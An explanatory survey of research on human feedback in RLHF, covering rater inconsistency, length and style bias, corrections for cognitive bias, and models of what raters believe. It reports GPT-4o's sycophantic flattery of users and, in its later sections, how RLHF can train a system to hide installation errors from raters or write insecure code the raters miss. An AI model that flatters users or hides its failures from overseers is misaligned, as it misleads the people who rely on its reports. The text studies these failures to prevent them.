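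Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in normal use. The test measured thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. By these measures, people liked the model. But OpenAI had just added the same kind of feedback to the training, so any bias towards agreeable answers would have raised the test results too. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

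A user who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may sincerely give the answer a thumbs-up to show that they enjoyed it. A developer is mistaken to treat that as evidence that the advice was good. The user might give the same answer a thumbs-down a year later, after losing their savings. They also see only one answer when they press the button, so they can't compare it with a less flattering assessment.

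The buttons don't record how confident the user is, and recording it might not have helped, because praise for the plan would tend to make the user more confident in both the plan and the advice.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every rating reflects a real preference, and they distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from a rater who has no view. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact comes from misreading the task or the scale. The fourth kind is a genuine preference, which may still be weak.

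One proposal is to use consistency to distinguish settled views from other kinds of answers. A rater with a settled view should give the same answer on another day, when the wording changes, and when the two options appear in the opposite order. They should also take similar positions on related questions. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference, and answers that change with the order of the options suggest that the rater is taking shortcuts.

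**Repeated ratings in PRISM.** Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at people who had rated nearly the same exchange twice in PRISM, the dataset of conversations with raters from 75 countries. In 136 of the 683 pairs of ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The prompts were identical in 135 of these 136 pairs, but the model's answers were identical in only 65, so some raters may have been responding to a real difference between the answers.

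The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 136 out of 683, or 20%. The higher figure appears to come from 43,933 pairs that the researchers matched by prompt. These pairs can contain two different answers to the same prompt, which raters should score differently if one is better.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical: 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified all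 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but their method nearly guaranteed this result because it used generic content as one sign of a non-attitude.

The greeting example shows that the score was unstable, but it doesn't show that the rater had no preference. A person may think a greeting is fine without knowing whether "fine" means 50 or 100, and might still choose it over a rude reply every time. Many RLHF datasets contain comparisons of that kind.

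**Changes of wording in PluriHarms.** The other dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, contains 150 requests to an AI system, each of which the same 100 people rated for harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from the wording:

| Subject of the pair | Average, version 1 | Average, version 2 | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
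|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the app, many raters changed their scores a good deal, but these changes were noise, since they went both ways and nearly cancelled out. On the reactor, the changes leaned downward, and the average fell by 15 points. One rater gave the first version 100 and the second 0.

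In the reactor example, the wording may have biased the raters, or they may have seen a difference that the researchers dismissed. The first version is a request for ways to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms". The second is a request for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which is just as dangerous but sounds more like an engineering goal. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others could disagree.

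In four more pairs of requests, one was meant to be clearly more harmful than the other. Of the 392 pairs of ratings for these requests, 7.9% reversed the intended order by more than 15 points. These reversals are stronger evidence of careless or unstable judgement, though they also depend on the researcher's view of which request was worse.

### Does inconsistency show that a preference is missing?

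The finding that inconsistent raters change the majority verdict comes from a different measurement. No one in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

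A ratio near 0 means the rater gave everything in the theme a similar score. A ratio of 1 means the scores varied as much as a random selection of that rater's scores. The paper treats low ratios as a sign of stable preferences and high ones as a sign of weak, unstable or absent preferences. Raters with lower ratios tended to give higher harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65.

The problem is that requests on the same theme can deserve very different scores. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose their 150 requests to cover the whole range. A rater who carefully distinguishes a safety question from a plan for an attack will therefore give scores with high variance within the theme.

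Perfectly consistent raters can even reproduce the link with harm scores. Suppose five requests about weapons have harm levels of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and five about money have levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A strict rater always scores requests at level 4 or above as 100 and the rest as 0. A lenient rater always does the same with a cutoff of level 7.

| Rater | Average harm score | Ratio, weapons | Ratio, money | Average ratio |
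|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Lenient | 20 | 1.69 | 0 | 0.84 |

The lenient rater looks more than twice as inconsistent, so a filter based on this ratio would remove the lenient rater and keep the strict one. The example shows that the correlation can arise when every rater has a settled preference. It doesn't prove that this happened in PluriHarms, because the difference could shrink or reverse with other harm levels or cut-offs.

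Li and colleagues found that people who had seen more abuse online, or who used social media more, rated requests as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower scores. These differences were small (rater traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when combined with one another), but they suggest that some leniency reflects outlook. Ghafouri and colleagues found that similar traits did not predict the inconsistency ratio, so the ratio is not simply a proxy for a demographic group, but a filter could still remove people for holding a lenient view.

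The 13.2-point shift also overstates the effect of removing the less consistent half of the raters. It is the difference between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

To reach a verdict on each request, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and counted the request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the paper's figure of 18.6%. Li and colleagues chose 64% of the requests from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in scores can change a verdict. Comparing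 these results with those from removing a random half of the raters would show how many of the changes are related to consistency.

Repeating questions is a better test because it measures instability directly, as does the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can't show why people changed their minds. They also can't prove that consistent raters have good judgement, since raters who always pick the longer answer would pass every repeat.

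Asking people how confident they are is most likely to detect non-attitudes, where they have no real opinion. Many people will admit this if they can, since survey researchers have found that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a form offers "I don't know". Constructed preferences are harder to detect this way, because people may feel quite sure of a judgement they have just made. An unsettled preference also isn't necessarily an error. If someone prefers a balanced answer on three days out of four, a soft label of 0.75 describes them well.

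### Effects of the rating form

Since the wording and order of questions affect the answers, some researchers now study RLHF as a kind of survey. Hosking and colleagues had one group check answers for a list of errors before scoring their quality, while another group scored quality without seeing the list. Checking for errors made people's quality scores depend more on those errors. People who saw no list scored Falcon 40B slightly higher than MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76 on a five-point scale. Those who checked for errors preferred MPT, which had fewer errors of most kinds, by 3.77 to 3.66. These differences are small, but they show how changing the form could change which model a developer chooses.

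It is hard to say which group was biased. The list may have helped people notice real faults, or it may have changed what they cared about. Asking people how confident they were wouldn't settle this, because people in either group could be sure of their scores without knowing how the form had affected them.

A developer could also use such effects deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies with human participants on whether researchers can bring the preferences people express closer to a chosen preference model. This could help because a learner infers what people want more accurately when its preference model describes their choices well. However, people might learn to answer as the model predicts without their answers reflecting what they want any more accurately.

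Outsiders can rarely check for these effects in commercial systems. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 on, treating RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation. They conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well a deployed system reflects people's differing values. Open models are only of limited help, since according to Lambert, as of 2026 none comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

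## Can a bias be removed once it is named?

Suppose a developer has established that raters overrate long answers. The developer can add a term for length to the rater model, train the reward model on pairs that differ only in length, give less weight to judgements that look biased, or change how raters are asked. The first three require information that ordinary votes do not contain.

### An extra term for length

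Suppose that when two answers are equally good and one is 100 words longer, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. The developer can write this habit into the Bradley-Terry formula, with β at 1:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ × [length(A) − length(B)])

If we measure length in hundreds of words, γ is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The learner fits the rewards with this term in place, and the developer then uses only r to train the system. When votes on a pair split evenly, the reward difference and the length term must cancel out, so an even split is evidence that the shorter answer is better. For pairs that differ by 100 words, the correction looks like this:

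| Share choosing the longer answer | Longer answer's reward minus the shorter one's | Share expected without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.405 | 40% |
| 60% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.44 | 61% |
| 90% | 1.79 | 86% |

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added a term for length to the rankings of a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The term is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 20 extra words count for more between two short answers than between two long ones. The paper also added terms for headings, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

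The difficulty is finding γ. If we add 0.1 to every answer's reward for each 100 words and subtract 0.1 from γ, all the predicted votes stay the same. So a reward model that can score length directly can't learn from ordinary votes how much of the preference for long answers is bias. In the example, we can calculate γ from the 60% only because someone already knew that the answers were equally good.

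The Arena ranking partly avoids the problem because it gives each language model one score for all its answers. It can then estimate γ from how votes change when the same model writes more or less. But a model's longer answers may also be better, in which case γ includes the effect of their higher quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. Arena later extended the method to positive tone, calling it *sentiment control*, and gave the same warning.

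*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can in theory identify the factors that should count, even without a measure of the misleading ones. The missing information comes from the proof's assumptions about how both kinds of factor produce the text.

### When length goes with quality

Suppose the longer answer in a typical pair really is better, by 0.44. Adding the bias of 0.405 gives about 0.85, so 70% of raters choose the longer answer. A developer who treats the whole preference as bias would set γ to 0.85. In another pair, 65% of raters choose the longer answer, which corresponds to 0.62. Subtracting the correct γ of 0.405 shows that the longer answer is better by 0.21, but subtracting the developer's γ makes it appear worse by 0.23, and training would teach the system to leave out useful content.

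In some datasets, length and quality are almost impossible to separate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared answers that researchers had generated at different levels of quality. The longer answer was the better one in 99.3% of pairs, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then generated new answers with the lengths reversed and asked returning annotators to judge them. Even this did not isolate the length bias, because asking a model for a certain number of words can also change the quality of its answer.

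*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested whether adjusted rankings track capability better than unadjusted ones. It used about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a comparison website run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and features of language such as varied vocabulary moved 36 models by at least ten places. The unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered the correlation to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635.

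The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven capability benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. The formatting adjustment's effects were all within the margin of error, so it may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Benchmarks of science and programming also leave out much of what people reasonably want from an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

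*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), an earlier paper, reported a result that looks more favourable. It corrected a language-model judge's verdicts by predicting what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's rankings and Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase is good evidence that the correction brought the judge closer to human voters. It can't show that correcting the human votes would bring them closer to real quality, because the human votes were the standard of comparison.

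A single value of γ may also be too simple. In the French votes, a one-standard-deviation difference in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. A single linear term would correct too little for length among shorter answers and too much among longer ones.

Several methods apply similar corrections to reward models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains one model to predict rewards from length, and penalises the reward model for any correlation between its scores and those predictions. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects the scores of a finished reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects scores while the model is in use, for length, paragraph breaks and three other features of style. Removing the whole correlation with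 length is right only if longer answers are no better on average.

Reward models may even be biased against length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models tended to give lower scores to longer solutions to mathematics problems. A developer who assumed the usual preference for length and subtracted it from the scores would make this bias worse.

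### Pairs that differ only in the biased feature

Researchers can separate length from quality more directly by making the comparison pairs themselves. They take an answer, pad it without adding anything useful, and ask people to compare the two versions. If people choose the padded version 60% of the time, researchers can use that rate to set the length term. They can also train the reward model on such pairs.

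*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people and four reward models on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with each reward model's choice.

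The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward model favoured them (0.36). Some of what looks like bias in raters may therefore arise when a reward model exaggerates a weak pattern in their votes. In the training data, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, though some of the answers with lists were probably better.

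To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons in which neither answer had the feature. They added it to the answer people had rejected, kept the same winner, and trained the models further on these pairs along with some ordinary ones. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the changes differed widely:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
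|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Scores on RewardBench barely changed. With only 100 pairs per feature, the three smaller changes could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so there was no excess to remove.

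The training pairs make overcorrection likely because the added feature always appears in the rejected answer. The reward model can then learn that lists are bad, when it should learn that they don't matter. A pair labelled as a tie would teach the model to ignore the feature, because training on it stops once the two scores are equal. When the answer with the added feature is labelled as worse, training keeps lowering its score however low it already is. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which first searches for a reward model's biases automatically, also adds each bias only to the rejected answer.

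It is also hard to change one feature and nothing else. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The padded version also mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. A reader could reasonably prefer it for those details.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses ties and doesn't need a list of biases. A language model first names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse. The reward model learns from these pairs what should affect the score. To make the ties, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. If a long and a short answer about photosynthesis follow a question about car tyres,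 neither answers it, so the reward model has to learn to score them equally despite the difference in length.

This method raised accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points on average, 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues measured these gains on benchmarks and did not collect new human votes on pairs like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The method also uses a language model to identify which qualities matter, so if that model favors longer answers, length could be rewarded again as "thoroughness".

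*DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model relies on style by rewriting the preferred answer in a plainer form with the same content and checking how much its lead over the other answer changes. If the answer leads by 1.2 points before the rewrite and trails by 0.3 afterwards, style accounted for 1.5 points and decided the ranking. A developer can make this check without knowing which answer is better, as long as the rewrite preserves the content.

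### Giving suspect judgements less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β from one judgement to the next. It looks at reasoning errors that psychologists have studied for decades. In the best-known example, people read that Linda was a philosophy student who cared about social justice, then decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and a feminist. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

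A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the chance that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. The judgement then gets its own β:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. For their main experiment, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which gives these values:

| Estimated chance of bias (D) | β |
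|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

In practice this is close to an on/off switch. If the judge finds the chosen answer even slightly more likely than not to be biased, the preference for that answer has almost no effect on the reward model.

The main experiment used CogBias, a set of about 30,000 multiple-choice cases that other researchers wrote to test language models for 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they class as a social bias, and reduced each case to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated human raters by giving each question one label in favour of the correct answer and three in favour of the biased one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral 7B, a small open language model, with reinforcement learning.

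The resulting model answered 67.6% of 2,900 test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% for Mistral before this training and about 1.7% for models trained on the same labels with a fixed β. The accuracy of another small model, Qwen3 8B, rose from 45.8% to 60.0% with training. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

The collapse with a fixed β is expected because, as with the crowd that overrated length, the reward model has to score the biased answer higher when three out of four labels favour it, whatever single β is used for the question. The fixed-β models show how much harm such labels can do, but they are a weak baseline for judging a remedy.

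An experiment on a smaller dataset, BRU, confirms this. Accuracy was 9.4% when Horter and colleagues set β by how likely a question was to provoke bias, which gave every label on that question the same β. It rose to 54.6% when β depended on the answer the rater had chosen. Lowering β on all pairs that differ in length has the same weakness, unless the reward model learns from other comparisons what it should have learned from those pairs.

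Mistral scored 42.4% before training, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Training rewarded the model for replying in a form that the software could read as A or B, so part of the 25-point gain may come from learning to follow the format.

### Would the judge's own verdicts do as well?

The judge in the main experiment identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs it had not seen before. This figure includes a correction. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias, 580 in all, to find the types of bias the judge usually got wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those types. They also chose k and θ by testing how well different values separated correct answers from biased ones. The method therefore depends on known right answers at several points, even though the judge never trained on them.

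If the judge can tell which answer is better, a developer could use its verdict as the label. Horter and colleagues don't report a comparison with this approach, but their results suggest that it would do at least as well here as their method. Every question in the training data has labels for both answers, and β removes nearly all the labels that conflict with the judge. Almost all the remaining labels therefore match its verdict, so the simulated raters add almost nothing.

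They may even do harm. Suppose the judge is right on 82 questions out of 100. On those, one correct label per question survives. On the other 18, three biased labels survive, so the reward model learns from 82 correct labels and 54 biased ones. With the judge's verdicts as labels, it would learn from 82 and 18. This could explain why accuracy fell as the share of biased labels rose:

| Correct to biased labels | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with varying β |
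|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With equal numbers of each label, the trained model was right about as often as the judge. On BRU, a stronger judge identified the biased answer 98.0% of the time, but the trained model reached only about 50%. That figure is imprecise because the dataset has 205 questions, 21 of them for testing.

The gain also depended heavily on how accurately the judge identified each type of bias. On the 21 types where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, the varying β raised the trained model's accuracy by more than 80 points over the fixed-β model. On the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues stress that a poor judge did not lower the model's accuracy further, but the fixed-β models' accuracy was already near zero.

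They also tested a noisier judge by adding random errors to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. On average, the scores still separated correct from biased labels more widely when the judge was right than when it was wrong. For this test, they recalculated β but did not train new models.

Real raters could contribute more than the simulated ones. They would usually give one label per pair, and some would have information that the judge lacks. But if the judge rates the two answers equally likely to be biased, β is about 0.05 whichever one the rater picks, so the rater's choice has little influence in the cases where human help is needed.

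Lowering β also discards a judgement that an extra term would reinterpret. Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer an answer that is 100 words longer. With the length term, the learner allows for the 60 votes that the longer answer would get, given the bias, if both were equally good, and estimates that the longer answer is better by 1.79. If a judge instead treats each vote for the longer answer as suspect, only the ten votes for the shorter answer count, and the learner ranks the shorter one higher. A judge that reads both answers carefully could avoid this mistake, but the learner still could not use the fact that the majority was much larger than the bias would explain.

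*Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the reward model's loss on different parts of RM-Bench, then calculates the weights that should produce the desired change and retrains the model. This method uses a benchmark instead of a judge's assessment of whether a rater was biased, so the benchmark has to contain examples where the bias leads to the wrong answer.

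Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences can be paternalistic. They say they do this only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. This is a fair defence for the Linda question, which has a right answer. Overruling a rater who likes a warm tone or a detailed explanation would be harder to defend.

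### Changing how raters are asked

A developer can also try to prevent the mismatch between raters and the rater model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with a simple game in which participants learned to steer a delivery vehicle around a grid. Participants lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

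People could judge a route by the points it collects or by its regret, which is how far it departs from the best possible play. Suppose each move loses a point and each coin gains one. One three-move route picks up a coin but ends three squares further from the destination than it began, while another heads straight towards the destination. The first scores −2 and the second −3, so the first is better on points. But the vehicle then has to drive back, which leaves it 5 points worse off overall, so the second route has less regret. If raters vote for the second route and the learning algorithm treats their votes as judgments about points, it may wrongly infer that they dislike coins.

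Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one way of judging or the other. They displayed each route's points or regret, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended standard by a statistically significant amount:

| Change | People per group | Towards points | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
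| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in one game, test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing people the figure had a clear effect, but a developer can do that only if the true rewards are already known. Training is more practical, although the researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then a second game tired people out. Rewording the question is the easiest option. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" and the version meant to favour points was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

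Making people's choices fit the assumed model better did not always help the learner. Training people to compare points improved the fit, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to worse play than those learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the points model itself, because choices that follow it don't reveal enough about the reward function.

Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, so a poor decision could lead to a good result, just as winning the lottery is a good result even if buying the ticket was a poor decision. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant shift was towards judging the decision.

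These experiments did not use language-model answers, and they dealt with a mismatch between two sensible ways of judging. To reduce a bias toward longer answers, a developer could tell raters to ignore length, or ask which answer they would prefer if both were equally long. Testing this would require pairs of equally good answers that differ in length. If the change works, the share choosing the longer answer should fall from 60% to 50%. A fall to 40% would mean the change had introduced the opposite bias.

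## Can feedback be read through what the rater saw and believed?

In 2017, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball, and their approval trained the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that such approval is still useful. The raters approved because they believed the hand was grasping the ball, so a system that accounted for this belief could learn to reward grasping instead of hovering.

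The length term in the previous section corrects for a habit that distorts raters' choices. This section covers raters whose preferences may be sound but who are mistaken about what happened.

### From events to a vote

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe feedback as a chain. An AI system does something, and the rater observes part of it. From this the rater forms beliefs about what happened, works out how good it is on average under those beliefs, and votes:

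V(observation) = sum over possible events of P(event | observation) × r(event)

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × [V(A) − V(B)])

The second line is the Bradley-Terry formula with V, the value the rater expects, in place of the true reward r. Using V assumes that raters calculate averages over every possible event, which people don't really do. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their model.

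Suppose a system installs a program and the rater sees only the log, the text record of the installation. If the installation fails, the system can leave the error message in the log or hide it. A rater who sees a log with no error message thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that it failed and the system hid the message.

| What happened | Log | True value | Value the rater expects |
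|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Clean | 3 | 2 |
| It failed and the error is visible | Error | 0 | 0 |
| It failed and the error is hidden | Clean | −2 | 2 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know to fix it. The rater expects a clean log to be worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2, whichever event produced it. With β at 1, the rater prefers a clean log to one with an error 88% of the time.

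An ordinary reward model is trained as if the rater saw everything. If it takes the full record of events as input and learns from these votes, it gives successes and hidden failures the same score, 2 points above visible failures. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to hide its errors whenever an installation fails.

### Hiding failures and proving successes

Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF favours whichever system looks best to the rater, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. They describe two ways in which such a system can differ from the one that is really best. Both follow from a simple identity:

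apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

In the example, the rater overestimates a hidden failure by 4 and underestimates a success by 1. Training can exploit either error. Hiding failures exploits the overestimate, and Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A system shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater than the truly best system does and the rater overestimates it more on average. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

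The underestimate gives the system an incentive to prove that it succeeded. Suppose it can print a long report that convinces the rater the installation worked, but having to read the report makes the result worth 0.5 less to the user. The true value falls from 3 to 2.5, while the apparent value rises from 2 to 2.5, so training favours the report. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the rater underestimates the system less but the system performs worse. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with an adviser going over last week's work, when spending 15 minutes on it would have left time to discuss what to do next.

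Their main theorem covers cases where the system that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best system doesn't look best. In these cases, the system that RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best system, so by the identity its average overestimate must be higher, its average underestimate must be lower, or both. The theorem does not give the size of the loss. Lang and colleagues argue that the same problems arise with direct preference optimisation.

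Lang and colleagues illustrate each failure with a small simulation. In one, a system installs graphics software and can suppress the error messages. In the other, it installs the numerical computing package NumPy and can choose a long log instead of the default, which shows nothing when the installation succeeds. They calculated how suspicious of a missing message a simulated rater would have to be for the system's behaviour to change. The trained systems changed behaviour exactly where predicted in the first simulation, and in all but four settings of the second. These results support the calculations, but they don't show how often real raters hold beliefs that lead to these failures.

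### What a known belief rule can recover

Now suppose the learner knows that this rater takes a clean log to mean an 80% chance of success. If we set the value of a visible failure to zero, the votes give the learner one equation:

0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = 2

Many pairs of values satisfy it:

| Value of success | Value of a hidden failure | Expected value of a clean log |
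|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |

Training on the last row would teach a system to fail and hide the failure. More votes on the same two kinds of log can't rule this row out, because lowering the value of success by 1 and raising the value of a hidden failure by 4 doesn't change the average.

Lang and colleagues prove the general version. A learner with the correct belief rule and unlimited comparisons can recover the values of events up to a constant and any change that leaves every expected value the same. They call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. Some settings have none, but in others it is large enough that a reward function can fit all the feedback and still train a worse system than ordinary RLHF would.

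An observation that produces a different belief can remove the ambiguity. Suppose some logs include a screenshot that makes the rater certain the installation worked but doesn't otherwise affect the value. Votes on these logs show that success is worth 3. The equation then gives −2 for a hidden failure, even though no rater knowingly judged one.

The result depends on the 80% being right. If the learner assumed 70%, it would value a hidden failure at −0.33, and if it assumed 90%, at −7. Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values, as long as there was no ambiguity to begin with. But the size of the errors in the values also depends on what the rater believes. Here the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed belief, because a rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure reveals little about how bad it would be.

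Lang and colleagues also tested whether knowing the belief rule improves training, using four versions of their two simulations. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in all four. A learner that knew the simulated rater's beliefs found it in three, but in one of these the theory predicted that the feedback would not be enough to determine the answer, and they attributed the success to luck. The other two successes were in the NumPy simulation, where the feedback does determine the values. There, a run's value is the sum of its steps' values, which rules out changes to the values that the votes alone would allow.

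### Where would the belief rule come from?

In these simulations, the researchers wrote the belief rule themselves. With real people, the learner would have to find it, and votes alone can't reveal both beliefs and values without further assumptions. A rating form could ask directly, "How likely is it that the installation worked?" The answer would be uncertain feedback about an event instead of a preference. It wouldn't have to be accurate, because the learner needs to know what the rater believes, but it would have to be the belief that actually guides the rater's vote. A developer could also ask only about possibilities someone had already thought of.

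A belief rule can also go out of date during training. If 20% of clean logs come from runs with a hidden failure, the rater's expected value of 2 is correct on average. If training then teaches the system to hide more failures, and the share rises to half, the true average value of a clean log falls to 0.5. A rater who hasn't noticed still expects 2. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who always knew exactly how the system behaves would not be fooled on average, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

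### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré start from a practical objection to the 2024 model: people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of events that might have produced a log. They think about a few features, such as whether code is valid and whether it is secure. Two sums then describe a piece of code:

true value = sum over features of (amount really present) × (weight)

rater's score = sum over features of (amount the rater believes is present) × (weight)

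The weights are the rater's values, and they are the same in both sums. A belief model consists of a list of features, a rule for how much of each is really present, a rule for how much of each the rater believes is present, and anything known in advance about the weights. Such a model also covers raters who see everything but don't understand it, like those who missed most of the factual errors that researchers found in the same answers.

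Lang and Forré give an example in which a rater judges code and misses a security hole. Suppose the rater believes the code is valid and has no other relevant feature, and scores it 1. The weight for validity is therefore 1. If the rater never notices a security hole in any of the code, the weight for security holes doesn't affect any score, so the learner could give that weight any value, including a positive one that would train the system to write insecure code.

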